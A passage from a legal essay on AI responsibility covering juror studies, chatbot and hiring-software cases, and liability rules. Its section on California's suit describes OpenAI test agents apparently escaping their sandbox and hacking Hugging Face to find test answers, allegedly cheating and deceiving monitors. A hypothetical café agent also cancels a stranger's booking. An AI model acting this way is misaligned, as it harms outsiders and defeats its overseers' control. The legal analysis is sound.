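Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a user who asked for money is less guilty of the resulting crime than one who asked for the crime itself. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants then blamed the user less, but their judgments of the AI stayed much the same. It seems people may blame one human less because another human was involved, not only because a machine was.

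*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) found a similar shift among 300 people who read a story about a flawed legal recommendation. As the AI's role grew from finding documents to doing most of the analysis, the responsibility readers assigned to the human reviewer fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The reviewer's authority shrank at the same time, so readers may have been responding to that loss of control rather than to the AI's apparent agency.

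### Jurors who cannot blame the machine

Jurors in an American negligence trial can't assign a share of fault to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who might be assigned that share instead. They asked 199 mock jurors to judge two of four accidents each. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

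Three jurors considered a case in which an author's manuscript leaked after an editor put it into an AI system. At first, all three assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed widely. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the author could recover under a rule that deducts the victim's own share of the blame.

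| Juror | Author | Company | Editor | Author could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, while the second spread it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, although the facts had not changed. In 73% of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. The figure falls to 27% if spreading the share proportionally counts as neutral.

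The study by Nguyen and colleagues is the best evidence that blaming a machine can cost a victim money. It does not show that agency verbs are the cause, because the study did not vary the wording. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI in the story (the correlations were 0.12 and 0.11).

### From survey participants to judges

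The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, not judges or officials. They read short stories and mostly answered alone, whereas judges hear opposing lawyers, must give reasons and can be overruled. None of the experiments varied the words of a statute. In two cases discussed earlier, agency language did not distract judges from the company or person behind the system. The Court of Justice called a credit score a decision and applied the rules on such decisions to SCHUFA, while the majority in *Quoine* focused on the programmer rather than the trading programs.

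Jurors may not be very sensitive to legal rules either. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about rules that greatly changed who paid once fault crossed a certain percentage. Only 10 of these participants' 258 judgments crossed that threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a rule. If a rule that affects large sums changes so few findings, a single verb in a definition will probably change fewer.

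The risk may be greater where nobody argues the other side, as when a company writes its own incident report or an army investigates its own strike. An investigator who starts from "the drone selected the tractor" might examine the drone's software and never ask who approved its target profile.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving military lawyers the tractor case with one of two definitions. In one, the weapon "selects and engages" targets; in the other, it "matches sensor data to a stored profile and fires". Half of each group would also read a clause stating that commanders remain responsible. The lawyers would rate each person's responsibility separately and list whom they would interview. If "selects and engages" shortened that list only when the clause was missing, drafters could keep the wording and add the clause.

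## Who answers in law for what a system does

An attribution rule is a legal rule that treats what a machine does as the act of a named person or company. A clause stating that commanders remain responsible is one example. Using a verb such as "decides" or "selects" for a machine leaves an accountability gap only if no attribution rule applies. A statute can use "decides" for loan software without leaving this gap if another law makes the lender answer for each decision.

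The rules for armed conflict often contain only a general statement that people remain responsible. Civilian law is more developed because courts and legislatures have dealt with automatic orders, sales and payments for decades.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

A contract needs two parties who agree, but by the 1990s companies had computers that ordered goods from each other without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, calls such systems "electronic agents". It defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

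Suppose a shop's software orders 1,000 umbrellas whenever stock falls below 200, and a supplier's software accepts the order. The shop has to pay, even if its owner was asleep. The act's official comment explains that the program is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The act therefore uses "agent" to mean a kind of tool, although in ordinary law an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. The drafters expected that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously and not just automatically, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

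The shop's position is less clear if the software orders 100,000 umbrellas because of a bug. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which writes model laws for states to adopt, addressed such cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person is not released just because the action was unexpected. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

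A supplier who normally receives orders for 1,000 umbrellas should probably suspect a mistake when one arrives for 100,000. The supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 1,500, so the shop would have to pay for the extra 500.

This rule might have changed the result in *Quoine*, in which software bought ether at roughly 250 times the going rate, which the buyers could hardly have expected. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the seller's programmer actually knew. The model law also counts what the seller should have known, which is closer to Jonathan Mance's dissent. But the model law has no force until a state enacts it, and it covers only what two contracting parties owe each other.

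### Air Canada's chatbot

In one Canadian case, Air Canada tried to separate itself from the chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund, but did not get it.

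In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

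The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was small. Its reasoning would still be hard to reject, because a company that puts a chatbot on its own website invites customers to treat its answers as the company's.

That logic does not make companies liable for every false statement their chatbots produce. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a radio host, Mark Walters. The journalist recognised within about 90 minutes that the information was false, as Chang notes in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot and lost money as a result.

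### Workday as the employer's agent

In the Air Canada case, one company owned the website, ran the chatbot and sold the tickets. Responsibility is harder to assign when an employer buys screening software from another firm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. Every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

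American anti-discrimination law mainly binds employers, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let this theory proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it.

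Judge Rita Lin relied on the allegation that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", but took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The maker of the spreadsheet has decided nothing about those workers. The order also rejected an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

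The agent in this ruling is Workday, the company, not its software. Describing the software as taking part in decisions made the company answerable when it might otherwise have avoided the claim. Critics of agency verbs fear that such language will instead let companies blame their machines.

Later rulings have mostly favoured Mobley:

- In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.
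- In July 2025, the judge added features of HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought, whose recommendations go to human recruiters.
- On March 6, 2026, the judge held that federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some California claims with permission to amend them, as HR Dive reported.
- On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed amended claims under California law, even for people elsewhere applying for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. A claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, also survived, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

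No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did, and says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". If employers make every decision, as Workday claims, then Workday looks more like a company that sells spreadsheet software.

Control is a weak point in the agency theory. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, an agent acts subject to the control of the person it acts for, called the principal. Employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people, so it is odd to say they control it. Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control, whether or not it uses that right. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

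This argument is persuasive about the power to overrule a rejection, which concerns the task the employer handed over, but less so about the power to end the contract. Customers can usually end a contract with any supplier, and having that power does not make a window cleaner, for example, their agent.

Chang would use "decisional weight" to determine which vendors are agents. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone sees their files, or if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if it supplies a database of candidates without scoring them. By this measure, the firm that sold Dana's employer its ranking software would probably be an agent, although Dana's high rate of agreement alone would not prove it.

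California's employment regulations have included a similar idea since October 2025. They define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer to "exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. Chang counts these regulations, the judge's orders and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as three independent sources that support the same view. The complaint is weak support because plaintiffs naturally repeat a theory that the judge has already accepted. The regulations matter much more because they do not depend on how one judge interprets a federal statute.

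### The defence that California removed

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to lawsuits against defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

AB 316 repeats California's general definition of AI, including the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". A defendant might have used that phrase to argue that a system with its own objectives had broken the link between the company's conduct and the harm. The law keeps the definition but bars that defense, which is what Brookings and other critics of agency verbs should want from an attribution rule.

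It does not make anyone liable, so it does less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The plaintiff must still prove every element of an ordinary claim. The defendant can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, point to the fault of other people or companies, and raise any other defence.

The permitted arguments can closely resemble the forbidden one. A developer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent would do, and support this with the same evidence that the agent found the method without help. Because the second argument is about the developer's conduct, the plaintiff can answer it by showing that similar agents had already misbehaved or that the developer never tested for such behavior. The agent's autonomy is then one of several facts that bear on whether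 the developer took reasonable care.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive avoids much of that dispute by making manufacturers liable without fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Member states had until the same date to put it into national law.

The injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Nobody has to show that the manufacturer was careless. Three changes matter most for AI:

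- **Software is a product**, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. The exception is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.
- **Learning after sale counts.** In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers how its ability to learn or acquire new features affects its safety. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
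- **Proof is easier.** A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

The directive deals with learning better than most definitions of AI do. Article 3(1) of the AI Act does not determine who pays for what an adaptive system does, whereas the directive makes the manufacturer pay, even if the dangerous behaviour appeared after the sale, as long as it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control.

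A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time it controlled the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. This defence could still matter a great deal, though member states may remove it in some circumstances.

The directive leaves large gaps in compensation. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only natural persons can claim, and property used exclusively for work is excluded. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty system gets nothing under the directive, and neither does a company whose servers an agent has damaged.

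In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these claims. The proposal dealt with claims under national fault rules and would not have created liability without fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it later did so.

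For example, an applicant might be able to prove that a lender ignored its duty to monitor a scoring system, but not that better monitoring would have changed her score. The presumption would have required the lender to disprove that causal link. Without it, she depends on her country's rules of evidence and on rights such as the right to an explanation of an automated decision. Such claims remain possible in principle, but Europe has no uniform way of proving them. This mainly affects claims against users of AI and for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

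### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out holding an AI system itself legally responsible. In 2022, Idaho barred legal personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

These laws respond to a fear that Joanna Bryson and others raised after the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons". They feared that companies would shield themselves behind such robots. The laws prevent this, but they do not name anyone for a victim to sue. The CCW drafts contain a similar provision that obligations fall "not on machines".

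An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would deny AI personhood and make a system's owner or user responsible for harm it causes, while leaving developers liable for defects. This is a much more useful model than denying personhood alone, because it also assigns responsibility for harm.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is testing how far existing law reaches when agents act in ways their developer did not instruct. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. According to KQED, the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they entered its systems using stolen credentials and a previously unknown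 vulnerability.

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

According to KQED, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to break into another company. A lawyer might say that an employee who did this had gone beyond their instructions, but the agents were still heading for the outcome that the test rewarded.

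California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could escape. It also alleges, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards it uses in released models and ignored clear signs of escapes in the preceding weeks.

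The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to the complaint, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The complaint also alleges that these models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with its claim that the harm was foreseeable, because a company can foresee that an unpredictable system will do something harmful without foreseeing exactly what. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open can likewise foresee that someone may be hurt without knowing which way the tiger will go.

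The complaint is full of agency verbs, describing models that cheat on tasks, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive the programs that monitor them. The state uses this language to show what OpenAI knew about its models, so worse alleged behaviour leaves the company less excuse for weak safeguards. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

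OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The reply could help OpenAI in court, because what other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but it could also hurt, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. Much will depend on what OpenAI knew before July.

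The state bases its case on two laws that do not require it to prove that the agents intended anything. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance covers interference with a community's shared rights, and the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. It is uncertain whether AB 316 applies, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state.

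The penalties might be modest. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

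A ruling for California would show that a developer can be liable for failing to contain agents that acted against its wishes. It would not settle what a private victim could recover, because the state and a person suing for an injury have to prove different things.

### A cancelled boiler repair

A smaller case shows what a private victim would face. Suppose a café's freezer breaks on a cold Friday in January 2027. The café has bought an AI agent from a software company, and the owner tells it to get the earliest possible repair. The local heating and refrigeration firm is booked up until Tuesday. The agent finds that the firm's website lets it cancel other customers' bookings, so it cancels a Saturday booking and takes the slot.

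The cancelled booking belonged to Ruth, whose boiler has failed. Her pipes freeze and burst. She ends up in hospital with hypothermia, and the water does €9,000 of damage to her home. Nobody at the café or the software company imagined the agent would cancel a stranger's appointment.

The rules on automated contracts might bind the café to pay for the Saturday repair. They don't help Ruth, who has no contract with the café or the software company. She has three main ways to claim compensation.

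**Negligence.** Ruth would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injuries. That would be difficult to show against the café, because its owner gave an ordinary instruction to a product sold for that purpose. She has a stronger claim against the software company, which could have made the agent ask permission before changing anything that belonged to someone else. This simple precaution doesn't require anyone to predict this particular trick.

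The company would reply that nobody could have foreseen burst pipes. Courts usually require the type of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, although the explosion was not.

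The result for Ruth would therefore depend on how the court described the risk. Her injury fits if the foreseeable danger was "an agent interferes with other people's bookings, and some of those bookings are urgent", but probably not if it was "an agent causes a flood". Published accounts of agents that attacked outsiders' systems support the broader description, and each new account makes it harder for a defendant to plead ignorance. The software company could also blame the repair firm for its insecure website, which might reduce the company's share of the liability or give Ruth another defendant.

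**Product liability.** In the EU, Ruth could use the new directive if the software company released the agent after December 9, 2026. She is a natural person, and her injuries and damaged home are covered losses. Her lawyers would argue that people are entitled to expect an agent not to cancel strangers' appointments. The company could be liable even if it had been careful. If the fault lay in the underlying language model, its developer might be liable too, as the maker of a defective component.

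The company's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect. A court should be sceptical, because testers could have given the agent a fully booked calendar and watched what it did.

American law is less settled, because state courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app to proceed. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive on claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

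If a café employee had cancelled Ruth's boiler repair to get the freezer fixed, the café would probably have to pay. Under agency law, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But this rule applies only if an employee has committed a wrong, and the Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither agents nor principals. A café that replaces the employee with software is therefore not liable under this rule for what the software does.

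| Route | Likely defendant | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Software company | It took reasonable care, or the type of harm was unforeseeable |
| Product liability in the EU | Software company, perhaps the model's developer | The agent was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Employer's liability | Café | A program cannot commit a wrong |

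Ruth has a good chance of compensation in the EU and a reasonable one in the United States. A bakery that lost a weekend's sales because the agent cancelled an appointment for its oven would be in a much worse position. The directive would not cover the bakery, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. A human employee who deliberately cancelled a competitor's booking might well be liable for interfering with the competitor's business, but if an agent did it and everyone behind the agent had been careful, there might be nobody to hold liable.

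### What remains of the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias predicted something like this in *The responsibility gap* (2004), three years before Sparrow's argument about weapons. Matthias holds that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and passes responsibility to the operator by explaining how the machine will behave. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings can end up following rules that neither the maker nor the operator wrote or could predict. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what the machines do.

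Matthias's argument is too pessimistic about who must pay. The law often makes people pay for things they could not control, such as an employee's mistake or a defect that no inspection would have caught. The usual justification is that they chose to take the risk and profited from it. The Product Liability Directive applies that reasoning to the machines Matthias had in mind.

Matthias has a stronger case about blame. The software company in Ruth's case could pay her even if no one deserves blame. That is acceptable for most accidents, and Ruth may care more about her floors than about finding someone to blame. It is less satisfactory when an agent does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

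When nobody was careless, the bakery and others whose losses fall outside strict liability also go uncompensated. This gap may be wider for open-source systems, whose creators may have sold nothing. A victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm has nobody to sue, even if the law entitles them to compensation.

Legislatures could close much of this gap by extending employers' liability to software. A company that uses a software agent would then be liable for the agent's acts whenever it would be liable for the same acts by an employee. This goes further than the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour, because the company could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

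The rule would reintroduce an agency verb. Employers usually escape liability when an employee acts wholly for the employee's own purposes, so courts would have to decide when an agent had stopped acting for the café. They could use a test like the one Ward and colleagues propose for intention. An expert would give the agent a free Saturday slot and see whether it still cancelled Ruth's booking. If it took the free slot, the cancellation was a means to the café's goal, and the café should be liable for it. If it cancelled anyway, perhaps because the software company's training had accidentally rewarded cancellations, the software company is the more obvious defendant.

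Ruth should not have to pay for that experiment before anyone compensates her. A better rule would let her claim the full amount from either business and leave them to divide the cost. Large companies already divide such costs by contract. Chang points out that Workday negotiates such terms with its more than 10,000 customers, and argues that these terms can reallocate the risk between vendor and employer. A café lacks that bargaining power and would probably have to accept the software company's standard terms. The legislature should therefore also stop vendors from using those terms to pass the whole cost to small customers.
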